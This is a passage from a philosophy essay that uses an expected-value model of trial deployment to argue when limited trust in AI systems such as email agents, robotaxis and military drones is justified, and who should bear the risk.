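Suppose a company is considering a machine that fails on either 1 per cent or 20 per cent of tasks, and the evidence makes the two rates equally likely. The company gains 1 from each success and loses 10 from each failure. On average, it would gain 0.89 per task (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10) at the lower failure rate and lose 1.20 at the higher one. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.16 per task, so if it had to decide now about all future work, it should refuse the machine.

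Now suppose that it uses the machine for 20 tasks, checks the results, and continues for another 1,000 tasks only if it has found no more than one failure. The good machine passes this trial with probability

**0.99²⁰ + 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.983,**

and the bad one with probability

**0.80²⁰ + 20 × 0.20 × 0.80¹⁹ ≈ 0.069.**

| Expected gain | Good machine | Bad machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
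| From the 20-task trial | +18 | −24 | −3 |
| From 1,000 further tasks, allowing for the chance of passing | +875 | −83 | +396 |
| Total | +893 | −107 | +393 |

The company pays about 3 for information that brings in about 396, a net gain of about 390 before the cost of checking 20 results. The trial would pay for itself even if only eight tasks followed it. A sceptic who thinks the machine has only a one in five chance of being good should still expect to gain about 93, and should refuse the trial only if they put that chance below about 11 per cent. People who disagree about how good a machine is can therefore often agree to try it.

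The company can run the trial without any confidence in the machine, and too much confidence would spoil it. Suppose the machine fails twice. A manager who started with even odds should now be about 90 per cent confident that she has the bad machine, and should stop. A manager who had talked herself into 99 per cent confidence that it was good would still be 92 per cent confident, and would carry on. So the trial calls for what Hieronymi describes as entrusting. The unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes is suitable only after the machine has passed, and perhaps not for long if its supplier keeps updating it.

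People have no reason to take the risk of testing a machine by relying on it if they can get the same information without doing so, as they can with hurricane forecasts. The argument for trusting a machine beyond the evidence applies mainly to machines that have to act before anyone can judge them, such as driverless cars.

The argument also fails if a single error is bad enough. If each failure loses 90 instead of 10, the good machine is still barely worth having, because it gains 0.09 per task, or 90 over 1,000 tasks. But the 20-task trial loses 171 on average, so the company would lose money even if the trial always identified the machine correctly. If one failure would bankrupt the company, it is about 59 per cent likely to go bankrupt during the trial, because the good machine has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once in 20 tasks and the bad one has a 99 per cent chance.

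Failures that nobody notices do a different kind of damage, because they let a bad machine pass the trial. With the loss again at 10, the average gain from the trial and what follows falls from 393 to about 205 if the staff notice only half of the machine's failures. If they notice only one in ten, the bad machine passes 94 per cent of the time, and the company loses about 122 on average, so it would have done better to refuse the machine. It is realistic to expect staff to miss failures in this way, since more than half of the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study handed in a meaningless model that they had built with an AI agent. Their employer would have learned very little from a trial of the agent with those users as judges.

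Limited trust is therefore a good way to gather evidence when early mistakes are tolerable, people can see them, and enough work remains for people to use what they learn. An AI agent that drafts emails for someone to read before sending meets these conditions. An autonomous weapon on its first real mission may meet none of them.

### When someone else bears the risk

In the example, the same company collects the gains and bears the losses. Suppose instead that passers-by bear 8 of the 10 lost in each failure. The company now gains an average of 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 2, or 0.40 per task, even from the bad machine, although the company and passers-by together lose an average of 1.20. The company has no reason to stop after a failed trial, or to hold a trial at all. Over 20 tasks, it can expect to gain about 14 while the passers-by lose about 17.

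Ryan observes that people who never choose to delegate anything to AI are also vulnerable to it. Likewise, the airmen whom Patriot crews shot down in 2003 had never chosen to trust the system's software.

One remedy is to make whoever deploys the machine pay for all the harm it does. If the company in the example has to pay the full 10 for each failure, it again has a reason to run the trial and act on the result. Some people object that liability would slow progress by making AI developers more cautious. Ryan replies that they should be cautious if their products can hurt people. But liability works only if a court can trace the harm and the company can pay, and even then money can't make up for a death.

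Refusing to trust can also harm other people. O'Neill gives the example of parents who mistakenly thought the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was more dangerous than the diseases, and so put other families' children at risk as well as their own. Driverless taxis may now present a similar choice. Given Waymo's record with pedestrians, someone who drives home because she distrusts its cars probably puts pedestrians in more danger than if she had taken one. These cases give people a reason to follow strong evidence for others' sake, but not to go beyond the evidence when that puts others at risk.

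A trial that endangers bystanders is easier to defend if they may benefit from the results. The first driverless taxis in San Francisco put pedestrians at risk, but many of those pedestrians now share the road with cars that seem to hit fewer people. Civilians living under an experimental drone's flight path are less likely to benefit, because the army that learns from the drone's mistakes may be their enemy.

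Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person entrusts another with something she cares about. In many of her examples the thing is the person's own, such as a stamp collection, a secret or her safety in a dark street. But a commander who sends out an unproven drone entrusts it with other people's lives. Parents also entrust someone else's safety when they leave a child at a day-care centre, but they have a strong reason to look into the centre first because few people would suffer more if something went wrong, whereas the commander might suffer very little if the drone failed.

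Baier suggests that proper trust should survive when both parties become aware of it, and that the trusted party should have had some chance to refuse it. It seems fair that the people at risk should also know about the trust and have a chance to refuse it. Before a company tests robotaxis in a town, it could tell residents how many crashes it expects, who will pay for them and what would end the trial, and the town could then vote. The people under the drone's flight path get no vote, so the commander needs evidence that would persuade someone in their position, not just his own willingness to take a chance.
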